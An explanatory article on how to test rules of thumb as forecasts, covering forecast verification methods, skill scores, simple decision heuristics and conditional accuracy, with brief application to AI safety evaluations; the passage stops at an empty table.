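# When rules of thumb hold, and how to test them: conditional accuracy, regimes and AI safety evaluation

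## What a rule of thumb claims and how to score it

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a simple rule that uses little of the available information to make a prediction or decision. Investors divide 72 by an interest rate to estimate how many years their money will take to double. Weather forecasters use the term "persistence" for the guess that tomorrow will be like today, which is often right over short periods. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) describes heuristics as mental processes that ignore part of the information, and treats how well they work in an uncertain world as an empirical question. How well a rule works depends on the conditions, partly because of the environment where people use it. A rule's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which its error stays within a stated tolerance, and people who rely on the rule seldom know where that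 domain ends.

Most of the methods for testing a rule of thumb come from meteorology, where comparing forecasts with outcomes is called forecast verification. They apply to any rule that produces a prediction, including the rules people use to judge whether an AI system is safe.

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, to judge whether it is safe to develop or release. Evaluators can seldom observe directly whether a system causes harm, because dangerous outcomes are rare and few have been recorded. Thorough tests take a lot of expert time and computing, and release decisions must be made before anyone has years of experience with the system. So evaluators reason from something easier to measure. They may treat a low test score as a sign of low danger, assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for the AI, extrapolate a trend, or predict a large model's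 behavior from smaller models. Each of these inferences is a forecast, so evaluators can score it with the methods meteorologists developed for scoring rain and tornado forecasts.

### Restating a rule as a forecast

A rule of thumb has to be worded precisely before it can be scored. *Forecast Verification* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2012), a handbook for atmospheric scientists, gives "turning milder later" as an example of a forecast that nobody can check objectively, because two honest readers may disagree on whether it came true. To be checkable, a rule needs an input, a prediction that follows from the input, a tolerance (how large an error still counts as a success) and a claimed scope (the cases its users think it applies to).

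The rule of 72 can be restated this way. Its input is a yearly growth rate in percent, and its prediction is a doubling time of 72 divided by that rate. Let the tolerance be 5% of the true value. Users rarely state the scope, but the natural reading is any constant growth rate. Luca Pacioli printed the rule in Venice in 1494, with the example that money at 6% doubles in 12 years. Unlike most rules of thumb, it can be checked against an exact answer. A sum that grows by a fraction r each year doubles after t years, where (1 + r)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

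| Growth rate | Rule of 72 (years) | Exact (years) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36.0 | 35.0 | +2.8% |
| 8% | 9.00 | 9.01 | −0.1% |
| 19% | 3.79 | 3.98 | −4.9% |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.71 | −15.8% |

The pattern in the last column arises from the logarithm in the exact formula. For small r, ln(1 + r) is very close to r, so the doubling time is close to 0.693 / r, or 69.3 divided by the percentage rate. As r rises, ln(1 + r) falls further below r, and the numerator needed for the exact doubling time rises from 70.0 at a rate of 2% to 72.1 at 8% and 85.5 at 50%. The figure 72 is therefore right near 8%, a little high below that and too low above it. It is also divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12, which makes mental arithmetic easier.

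The same formula gives the rule's domain of validity. At low rates the rule overshoots by at most 3.9%. At high rates it undershoots, and the error passes 5% at a growth rate of about 19%. With a tolerance of 5%, the rule therefore holds for every positive rate up to about 19%. With a tolerance of 1%, it holds only from just under 6% to about 10%. The domain depends on the tolerance, so a claim that a rule "works" is incomplete unless it states the tolerance.

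This derivation still assumes that the growth rate is constant. An investor who earned 8% last year and expects to double her money in nine years is relying on sound arithmetic, but also on a guess that she will keep earning 8%. Only a record of past returns provides evidence for or against that guess. Most rules of thumb depend entirely on guesses of this kind. They have no exact formula behind them, so finding their limits requires collecting cases.

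### Accuracy and skill in Finley's tornado forecasts

The classic record of cases dates from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the trial and the quarrel that followed. Finley's forecasts stated only whether conditions in a district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. When checking them, he treated them as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado", which is a stronger claim, since conditions can favour a tornado that never forms. He counted a "tornado" forecast as correct if a funnel cloud crossed the district within the forecast period, and he relied on some 800 stations to report funnel clouds. The districts were so large that a tornado could easily pass unseen, so, as Jolliffe and Stephenson point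 out, Finley was actually testing forecasts that a funnel cloud would come within sight of a station.

His results from March to May fit into a table with two rows and two columns of cases.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turned out right. Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who had never looked at a weather map could do better. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

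Gilbert's objection rests on the base rate, how often the predicted event happens in the cases considered. Here it is 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. When the base rate is very low or very high, accuracy mostly measures how much more common one outcome is than the other. If dangerous AI systems were as rare as Finley's tornadoes, a safety test that passed every system would be right about 98% of the time but miss every dangerous one.

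The remedy is to judge a rule against a reference forecast, the simple alternative that it has to beat. Skill is the proportional reduction in error that the rule achieves over that alternative:

skill = 1 − (error of the rule / error of the reference forecast)

A perfect rule has a skill of 1, a rule as accurate as the reference has a skill of 0, and a less accurate rule has negative skill. Finley was wrong 95 times, and always predicting "no tornado" would have been wrong 51 times, so his skill against that reference is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86.

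Finley did know something about tornadoes. When he forecast one, a tornado followed in 28% of cases; when he did not, one followed in 0.9%. Calculating accuracy separately for subsets like these can reveal what an overall figure hides. He also caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while a constant forecast of no tornado catches none. His overall accuracy suffered because he issued 100 tornado forecasts for 51 occasions, and plain accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, although most people in a tornado's path would consider the miss worse. Murphy recounts that a writer named Nichols made this point within the decade, arguing that the more serious the event, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning.

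The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of error. Suppose a rival had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over Finley's 2,803 cases. He would be wrong about 147 times on average, so Finley's skill against him is 1 − 95/147, or about 0.36. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, reports the same figure. The same 95 errors thus give a skill of −0.86 or +0.36, depending on the reference, so a skill figure quoted without its reference forecast is close to meaningless. Random forecasts are also easy to beat. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, warns that random chance is usually not the best standard of comparison and suggests the long-term average or persistence instead.

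The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted (54.9%) and subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which Finley had predicted one (2.6%), which gives 0.52. On this measure, Gilbert's forecaster who always says "never a tornado" scores zero, so he gains nothing from the base rate. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could show how good a set of predictions was, and preferred to show what weather had followed each kind of forecast. His advice is still good for a two-by-two table, where printing the four counts lets readers work out the measure that suits their purpose.

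### Squared error and probability forecasts

Many rules predict a quantity, such as a doubling time or a temperature, and for these "right" and "wrong" are too coarse. The usual measure is the mean squared error. For N forecasts x and outcomes y it is

MSE = (1/N) Σ (x − y)²

The *Forecast verification* guide works through ten daily temperature forecasts whose errors, in degrees Celsius, are 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1. The squared errors add up to 100, so the mean squared error is 10. The 6-degree miss alone contributes 36 of the 100, because squaring gives large errors more weight. This is sensible when large misses do the damage, but misleading when they come from a faulty thermometer. If a forecaster had predicted 14 degrees every day, the long-term average that the guide assumes, the mean squared error would have been 50.8. The skill of the ten forecasts relative to that baseline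 is therefore 1 − 10/50.8 = 0.80.

The same arithmetic works for probabilities. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed scoring a forecast such as "30% chance of rain" by its squared distance from the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The average over all forecasts is now called the Brier score; 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55 on either scale. That reference score is slightly generous, because a constant forecaster could not have known beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. With a constant forecast of 20%, which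 someone might have guessed from climate records, the reference score is 0.44.

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and his score achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest (best) when q equals p. She therefore does worse on average if she is either more confident or more cautious than her beliefs justify.

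When an event is rare, a forecast that reflects no knowledge can still get a good raw score. For Finley's cases, a constant forecast of 0% earns a Brier score of 0.0182, while Finley's own forecasts, read as certainties of 100% and 0%, score 0.0339. If "tornado" had instead meant a 28% chance and "no tornado" a 0.9% chance, in line with how often tornadoes followed each forecast, the score would fall to 0.0153. Always announcing the base rate scores 0.0179, so the skill would become positive, at 0.14. The maps and judgement behind the forecasts would be the same, but the forecasts would be better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities would agree more closely with observed frequencies.

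To check calibration, one groups forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event occurred in each group. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that rain was related to the stated chances, but that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day may be perfectly calibrated and still never distinguish a dangerous day from a quiet one.

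### Held-out data

The improved version of Finley's forecasts took its figures of 28% and 0.9% from the same 2,803 cases used to score it, which gave it an advantage it would not have on new cases. Jolliffe and Stephenson call this advantage artificial skill. The standard protection is to build and adjust the rule on some of the cases, then score it unchanged on the rest, which are called held-out data.

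Murphy reprints Finley's results by month. In March, a tornado followed 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts (14%) and 7 of his 728 forecasts of no tornado (1.0%). If those percentages are used as the probabilities for April and May, their skill relative to a constant forecast at the March base rate of 1.7% is 0.12. If the probabilities and base rate had come from April and May themselves, the skill for those months would have appeared to be 0.21. Little of the gap is due to chance in the fitting, because the rule has only two numbers to adjust. The gap arises mainly because tornadoes followed tornado forecasts more often in April and May (22 of 57, or 39%). Some of the May forecasts also covered 16 hours instead of 8. Scoring the rule only on the months that supplied its probabilities would not reveal such a change.

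Jolliffe and Stephenson consider holding back old cases only the second-best protection. Someone who designs a rule in June may already know roughly how April and May turned out, and that knowledge can shape the rule even if the data never enter a calculation. The cleaner test is to write down the rule, its tolerance and its reference forecast, then test the rule on events that happen afterwards.

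## Why simple rules work in some environments and fail in others

A test on new events shows whether a rule predicted well, but not why. Without knowing why, nobody can tell whether the rule will hold under conditions the test did not cover. Psychologists who study heuristics look for the explanation in the match between a rule and the structure of the environment where people use it. The closer the match, the more ecologically rational they call the rule.

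Much of this research is about choosing which of two options will turn out higher on something that can't be observed yet. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, gives the example of deciding which of two houses will bring the higher return over ten years. The location, age and size of each house are cues, which are features a buyer can see now that have some connection with the outcome. A statistician would weight each cue and add up the results. Simple rules leave out most of the cues or all of the weights, yet they often predict about as well. One reason is that they often select the same option as the weighted sum. Another is that they estimate less from past cases, so chance patterns in those cases distort their predictions less.

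### Take-the-best and unit weighting

Take-the-best is a rule for choosing between two options using a single cue. The user first ranks the cues by validity, which is the share of pairs a cue gets right among those where it favours one option. If a cue pointed to the right option C times and the wrong one W times, its validity is C / (C + W). The user then goes down the ranking to the first cue that favours one option, chooses that option and ignores the remaining cues.

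In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on the task of judging which of two German cities had more inhabitants. One cue was whether a city had a football team in the top league. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that the researchers expected to lose a little accuracy in exchange for simplicity, but take-the-best was more accurate than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for fitting weights. When they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, nobody chose take-the-best.

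Unit weighting, or tallying, uses all the cues but weights them equally. The user counts the cues that favour each option and chooses the option with the higher count, so she needs to know the direction of each cue but not its importance. In the 1970s several researchers found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. When the psychologist Robin Dawes presented such results at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him they were impossible.

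### When a simple rule matches a weighted sum

A weighted linear rule selects option A over option B if

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₖΔxₖ > 0

where wᵢ is the weight of cue i, and Δxᵢ is A's value on that cue minus B's. To keep the conditions short, suppose that a higher value is favourable on every cue, so that all weights are positive, and number the cues from the heaviest weight to the lightest. Şimşek reviews three structures that let a simple rule find the sign of this sum without computing it.

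Dominance is the easiest to see. Option A dominates option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one:

Δxᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Δxᵢ > 0 for at least one i

No term in the sum is then negative, so A wins whatever the weights are. Take-the-best and unit weighting also select A.

Cumulative dominance covers more cases, but its user must know the order of the weights. She keeps a running total of A's advantages, starting with the heaviest cue. The total must never fall below zero, and it must rise above zero at least once:

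Δx₁ + Δx₂ + … + Δxᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and > 0 for at least one i

Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of US coins. One pile holds 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins. The other holds 3, 5 and 1. The larger pile does not dominate the smaller, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But it has more dollar coins (6 against 3), more dollar and fifty-cent coins together (10 against 8) and more coins in all (12 against 9). Someone who knew the order of the coins' values, but not the values themselves, could therefore tell which pile was worth more. Regrouping the difference in value shows why:

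1.00 × 3 + 0.50 × (−1) + 0.10 × 1 = (1.00 − 0.50) × 3 + (0.50 − 0.10) × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 2.60

On the right-hand side, the differences in brackets are positive because the coins are in order of value, and the multipliers 3, 2 and 3 are the running totals. If no running total is negative, the sum cannot be negative.

Take-the-best agrees with the linear rule whenever cumulative dominance holds, if it uses the cues in order of weight. Unit weighting also agrees, but sometimes ends in a tie. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) compares an option with cue values (1, 0, 1) to one with (0, 1, 1). The first has the heaviest cue and cumulatively dominates, but both have two positive cues, so counting cannot separate them. The paper also shows that simple dominance becomes rare as the number of cues grows,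 while cumulative dominance remains common. With ten yes-or-no cues, each set by a fair coin, simple dominance holds in only 11% of pairs and cumulative dominance in 67%.

Weights are noncompensatory when each one exceeds the sum of all those after it:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ for every i from 1 to k − 1

The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 meet this condition. If the cues are yes-or-no features, later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best always agrees with the linear rule. Agreement is no longer guaranteed when cues can take larger values. The coin values 1.00, 0.50 and 0.10 also meet the condition, but take-the-best would choose one dollar coin over five fifty-cent coins, which are worth more.

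Each simple rule departs from the linear rule when the weights do not suit it.

| Weights | Option A | Option B | Weighted sums | Take-the-best | Unit weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | A 1.000, B 0.875 | A | B |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | A 0.40, B 0.60 | A | B |

Unit weighting fails with the steep weights in the upper row because it counts three minor advantages as outweighing one major one. Take-the-best fails with the flatter weights in the lower row because it stops after one cue and misses two others that together outweigh it.

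### How common the three structures are

Şimşek looked for these structures in 51 datasets on subjects from biology to sport, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. Şimşek fitted the linear rule by regularised regression, which shrinks the weights to keep them from fitting noise, and scored it on held-out objects. Şimşek analysed both the original data and a binary version, which recoded each numeric cue as "high" or "low" relative to its median.

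| Median share of pairs across the 51 datasets | Numeric data | Binary data |
|---|---|---|
| One option dominates, or the two are equivalent | 16% | 54% |
| One option cumulatively dominates, or the two are equivalent | 62% | 89% |
| The heaviest cue that differs gives the same decision as the linear rule | 85% | 96% |

Deciding on one cue at a time achieved a median of 96% of the linear rule's accuracy on the numeric data and 100% on the binary data. Noncompensatory weights cannot explain most of this agreement, because fewer than 1% of the fitted models had such weights in 32 of the 51 binary datasets. Such weights guarantee that the two rules agree on every possible pair, but the rules can agree on most pairs under much weaker conditions. With the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 from the table of failures, for example, take-the-best goes wrong only when both lighter cues oppose the heaviest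 one. This would happen in one pair out of 32 if the cue values were independent fair coin flips.

The one-cue-at-a-time rule did much worse in some datasets than its median results. In the worst numeric dataset, it was only 51% as accurate as the linear rule. The linear rule was right in at most 98% of pairs in any numeric dataset, so the simple rule must have been right in about 50% at most, no better than guessing. In the worst binary dataset, the simple rule was 79% as accurate as the linear rule.

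A simple rule can also agree with the linear rule and still be wrong. The linear rule's accuracy on numeric data ranged from 56% to 98%, with an average of 79%. Guessing is right about half the time, so the linear rule's skill relative to guessing ranged from 0.12 to 0.96. On the hardest dataset, a simple rule that always agreed with the linear rule would still be wrong in 44 pairs out of 100. Disagreement can even improve accuracy, as on one numeric dataset where the one-cue-at-a-time rule was about 11% more accurate than the linear rule.

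Someone who used take-the-best in practice might do worse than these figures suggest, because the simple rule's cue order and directions in this analysis came from the fitted linear rule. An ordinary user has to find them herself. Şimşek therefore concludes only that simple rules can succeed by imitating the linear rule.

### Bias and variance

Imitation can explain how a simple rule ties with a weighted one, but not how it wins. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the wins with a standard result from statistics, which splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

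total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe what happens when the same kind of model is fitted many times, each time to a different sample from the same environment. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted models. Variance measures how widely the models scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict.

Flexible models tend to have low bias and high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with the daily temperatures in London in 2000. They repeatedly drew samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials of increasing degree, starting with straight lines. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the sample more closely. Error on other days fell up to degree 4 and then rose, because the more flexible curves also followed chance fluctuations in the sample. In an artificial version where the true curve had degree 3, a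 degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial, although only the degree-10 polynomial could match the true curve.

For the same reason, a rule with nothing to estimate can win even when it is wrong. Suppose that an investor wants to know an asset's average monthly return, μ. She could average n past months, which gives an estimate with no bias but a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns. Or she could always assume some fixed figure c, which has no variance but a squared bias of (μ − c)². The fixed figure has the smaller expected error as long as

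n < σ² / (μ − c)²

If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the fixed figure is wrong by 0.2 points, the average becomes the better estimate only after more than 625 months of data, or about 52 years.

Simple rules should therefore do best when past cases are few and noisy. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 datasets in which regression fitted the known cases best, but both take-the-best and unit weighting predicted new cases more accurately on average. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, and the other two methods used 7.7. The results also depend on how researchers score the methods. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the German cities, and the complex methods did better once more than 40% of the cities served as training data. But Chater's team scored every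 method on all the cities, including those used for training. When Brighton repeated the comparison on held-out cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

Plain regression is a weak baseline for judging simple rules when data are scarce. Shrinking the weights improved the regression's accuracy in most of Şimşek's 51 datasets, by up to 19%. Shrinkage adds bias to reduce variance, so it provides some of the benefit of a simple rule without giving up the weights.

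Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, worked out how quickly someone can learn which way a cue points. Suppose a cue, read in the right direction, picks the correct option in a share p of pairs. After seeing one past pair, a learner infers the right direction with probability p. Her chance of deciding a new pair correctly is then p² + (1 − p)². For a cue with p = 0.7 this is 58%, which is 83% of the best accuracy she could reach with that cue. They show that this ratio is never lower than about 83% for any p.

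A coin toss would already achieve 71% of the maximum, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The learner has gained 8 of the 20 percentage points available above a coin toss. She learns faster with a stronger cue. If p is 0.9, one past pair takes her to 82% accuracy, a gain of 32 points out of a possible 40.

Şimşek and Buckmann then compared several methods on 63 datasets. With very few training pairs, unit weighting was generally the most accurate. When they trained every method on half of the objects in each dataset, unit weighting came last, with an average accuracy of 72.5%, against 74.3% for take-the-best and 74.7% for logistic regression, a weighted method for yes-or-no outcomes. The amount of past data is therefore part of a rule's domain of validity, because the same rule can go from best to worst on the same kind of problem as data accumulate.

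Low bias does not guarantee accurate predictions either. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues whose validities followed a noncompensatory pattern. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it predicted less accurately than a more elaborate version that ranked each later cue by its accuracy on the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided. In a second artificial environment, take-the-best was the more accurate of the two. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both environments. So even where take-the-best has been proven able to match the best weighted rule, it may still predict poorly after learning from a limited sample.

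### Equal division and the quarrel over optimisation

A well-known comparison of a simple rule with an optimal one comes from investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the highest expected return for a given level of risk. To use his mean-variance method, an investor has to estimate each asset's expected return, its variance and its covariance with every other asset, which makes 350 estimates for 25 assets. The equal-division rule, or 1/N, puts the same amount into each of N assets and requires no estimates. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

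Equal division can be badly biased. If a pension plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund, the rule puts 90% of the money into shares, whether or not that suits the saver. But its weights never depend on past data, so the rule has no variance (Neth and Gigerenzer, *Heuristics*, 2015).

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of investment data. Each month, they estimated each model's inputs from the previous ten years of monthly returns and used the model to set the next month's portfolio. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary, equal division ranked first of the 15 on certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one. It ranked fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the riskless rate by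 its volatility.

DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated how much data investors would need for optimisation to outperform dividing their money equally. With figures typical of the US stock market, the standard mean-variance method would require about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular account in which investors can switch to the mathematics in the year 2500, and warns that the research behind it is messier. The 500-year figure assumes stable markets, but the companies being traded are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

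An optimised portfolio can also fail to beat equal division without doing worse than it. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) describes the differences that DeMiguel and his co-authors found as statistically insignificant. Bowei Li, who studied how the choice of datasets affects such comparisons, reports a result less favourable to optimisation. The mean-variance rules he tested significantly outperformed equal division in no more than 10% of datasets, and most of the rules did worse than equal division overall.

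*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that equal division looks superior only because researchers estimated expected returns from short, rolling samples, which often produce implausible figures. Short samples do give imprecise estimates. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their average over 120 months has a standard error of 0.46 points a month, or about 5.5 points a year. An asset with a true expected return of 6% a year could easily appear to return nothing, or 12%. The paper reports that optimised portfolios usually outperform equally weighted ones when the inputs are simple but more sensible. Kritzman and colleagues defended this position again in September 2025, in an article published by the investment firm State Street. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) likewise finds that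 investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from the mean-variance approach, after transaction costs.

Kritzman and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2009 result rather than refuting it. Equal division performs about as well as optimisers that estimate expected returns from ten years of prices. The result does not extend to investors with better information about future returns, so it gives them no reason to ignore that information. For investors without such information, equal division is a strong reference forecast.

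### The hiatus rule

Shops and airlines want to know which customers have left for good, so that they can stop sending them offers. Experienced managers often use the hiatus rule, which counts a customer as inactive after a set period without a purchase, such as nine months. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) tested the rule against more sophisticated methods, including the Pareto/NBD statistical model, which estimates from past purchases whether a customer is still active. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, the sophisticated methods predicted which customers were inactive less accurately than the hiatus rule did.

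The bias–variance account plausibly explains this. One customer's purchases are a small and noisy sample, and the hiatus rule uses only one fact from them. But the rule needs no estimation only because managers have already chosen the nine-month cutoff. Their choice reflects experience of how often people buy from a particular business, and it may not transfer to another. A customer who buys one winter coat every November would count as inactive each August and return three months later.

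Beating a rival model also doesn't show how much skill a rule has. If most of the customers in a firm's records have left, the rule has to beat a reference forecast that labels every customer inactive to show skill.

### Recognising the fit beforehand

Any rule, however bad, works where it fits its environment, so saying this about a rule is useful only if people can recognise the fit before they know the outcome. In 2000 some critics raised a version of this problem, arguing that choosing the right heuristic for each situation would take the kind of complex reasoning that heuristics are meant to replace.

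Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000), in *Ecological rationality and its contents*, reply that the fit between a heuristic and its environment can be defined precisely. Take-the-best is an exact procedure, so researchers can state which environments favour it, such as those with noncompensatory cues, and check the claim by proof or simulation. They argue that choosing between heuristics can also be simple. People may learn by trial and error which one works, or use another rule of thumb to choose.

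Gigerenzer and Brighton add that what a person remembers limits which rules they can use. A visitor to a tennis tournament who has heard of only one of two players can bet on the familiar name, but cannot apply take-the-best, because she has no other facts to rank. People also seem to notice whether a cue is useful. Swiss cities that people have heard of tend to be large, but are no more likely than others to be near the centre of the country. In an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on name recognition to judge a city's population, but only 54% did so to judge its distance from the centre.

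These replies answer the charge that the claims are empty, because a claim with exact conditions can turn out false. They are less useful as practical guidance. In *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) acknowledge that most claims in the field have the form "if someone uses this rule in that environment, it will do well". Research on how people learn which rule suits which environment has mostly studied individuals learning from their own successes and failures, and Wang and colleagues see little progress beyond that. Learning from feedback also requires outcomes, which may arrive late, or almost never if the event is rare.

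Some of these conditions are easier for a user to check in advance than others. To find out whether weights are noncompensatory, she needs good estimates of them, and if she has those, she could use the weighted rule itself. To check a particular pair for dominance, she needs to know only the direction of each cue, and for cumulative dominance, only the order of the cues. She can also count her past cases and cues, and measure how much the cues overlap without knowing any outcomes. Wang and colleagues report that take-the-best generally does better, relative to other models, when cues overlap more.

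Not knowing which cues are best can itself be a reason to choose a particular rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a variant of take-the-best for this situation, in which people keep looking until two cues favour the same option. It works well when cues are easy to look up. Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters, because several rules are nearly equally accurate, as they were on average in Şimşek and Buckmann's datasets. But on one of those datasets, deciding by one cue was no better than a coin toss, and someone whose problem resembles that one cannot rely on the average. She needs to find a feature, observable before the outcome, that separates such problems from the rest, and then check the rule's accuracy on problems with and without that feature.

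## Measuring accuracy separately for each set of conditions

Conditional accuracy is accuracy computed only over cases that share a feature known before the outcome. A forecaster might compute it for winter days, for mountain stations or for the days when she felt most confident. If no formula gives the conditions under which a rule holds, the basic way to find them is to compare the rule's accuracy across these subsets. The comparison can mislead if the subsets have different base rates or if someone sorts the cases by outcome.

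### The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, based all of verification on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which gives the frequency of every combination of forecast and outcome. For yes-or-no forecasts, it is the two-by-two table with each count divided by the total. In Finley's trial, a tornado was forecast and occurred in 1.0% of cases, was forecast but did not occur in 2.6%, and occurred without being forecast in 0.8%. In the remaining 95.6%, no tornado was forecast and none occurred. Accuracy, skill and Peirce's measure are all calculated from these four numbers, and each omits some of the information they contain.

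There are two ways to break the joint distribution into parts. Write f for the forecast and x for the outcome, and read p(x | f) as "how often x happens among cases with forecast f". Then

p(f, x) = p(f) × p(x | f)

p(f, x) = p(x) × p(f | x)

Murphy and Winkler call the upper line the calibration-refinement factorisation and the lower line the likelihood-base rate factorisation. Both contain the same information, but they help answer different questions.

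| Factorisation | Question | Finley's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration-refinement | How often did he issue each forecast, and what followed it? | He forecast a tornado in 3.6% of cases. One followed 28% of those forecasts and 0.9% of the others. |
| Likelihood-base rate | How often did each outcome occur, and what had he forecast? | Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of cases. He had forecast 54.9% of them, and had also forecast a tornado in 2.6% of the cases without one. |

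Köppen's advice amounts to using the upper row, and Peirce's measure comes from the lower one.

Someone who has just heard a forecast needs p(x | f), because she knows the forecast but not the outcome. The other term, p(f), shows how much the forecasts vary. If a forecaster always announces the base rate, they don't vary at all. The term p(f | x) shows discrimination, which is how much the forecasts issued before an event differ from those issued before a non-event. A forecaster can discriminate well without being calibrated. If he says 40% before every rainy day and 30% before every dry day, he separates the two perfectly, but anyone who takes the 40% literally will underestimate the chance of rain, because it rains every time he says it.

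The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes is unwieldy for quantities such as temperature. If forecasts and outcomes can each take 50 values, the table has 2,500 cells. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, evaluated 590 forecasts of the daily high in Oklahoma City using both summary scores and the joint distribution, and found that the distribution gave a richer description. But 590 forecasts would leave most of the cells in a 2,500-cell table empty. Scoring a few large subsets is a compromise between the full table and a single score.

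To look for the limits of a rule, one adds a condition z to the table, such as the season or the type of terrain:

p(f, x, z) = p(z) × p(f | z) × p(x | f, z)

If z adds no information about x beyond the forecast f, then p(x | f, z) is the same for every z. If it varies with z, the same forecast corresponds to different probabilities under different conditions. Suppose that a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day, and that it rains on 50% of winter days and 10% of summer days. With equal numbers of winter and summer days, he is perfectly calibrated over the year but wrong by 20 percentage points in each season, an error that anyone who knew the season could correct.

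### How subsets add up to overall skill

Conditional skill scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a subset with terrible skill may affect the total score much less than one with mediocre skill. *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* (Richling, Grieger and Rust, 2025) gives a formula that relates the subsets' scores to the total.

Divide N cases into subsets that do not overlap, with nᵢ cases in subset i. Let Eᵢ be the rule's average error in that subset and Rᵢ the average error of the reference forecast. The overall errors E and R are then averages of the subset errors, weighted by the share of cases:

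E = Σ (nᵢ / N) Eᵢ  and  R = Σ (nᵢ / N) Rᵢ

Overall skill is 1 − E/R, which is the same as (R − E)/R. Putting the sums into the numerator gives

skill = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (Rᵢ − Eᵢ) / R

Multiplying and dividing each term by Rᵢ then separates out the skill within the subset:

skill = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (Rᵢ / R) × (1 − Eᵢ / Rᵢ)

Each subset therefore contributes its skill multiplied by its share of the cases and by the ratio of its reference error to the overall reference error. The formula works for any error that is an average over cases and equals zero for a perfect forecast, such as the mean squared error or the Brier score.

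Suppose that 80% of cases are ordinary and 20% are hard.

| | Share of cases | Reference error | Rule's error | Skill | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
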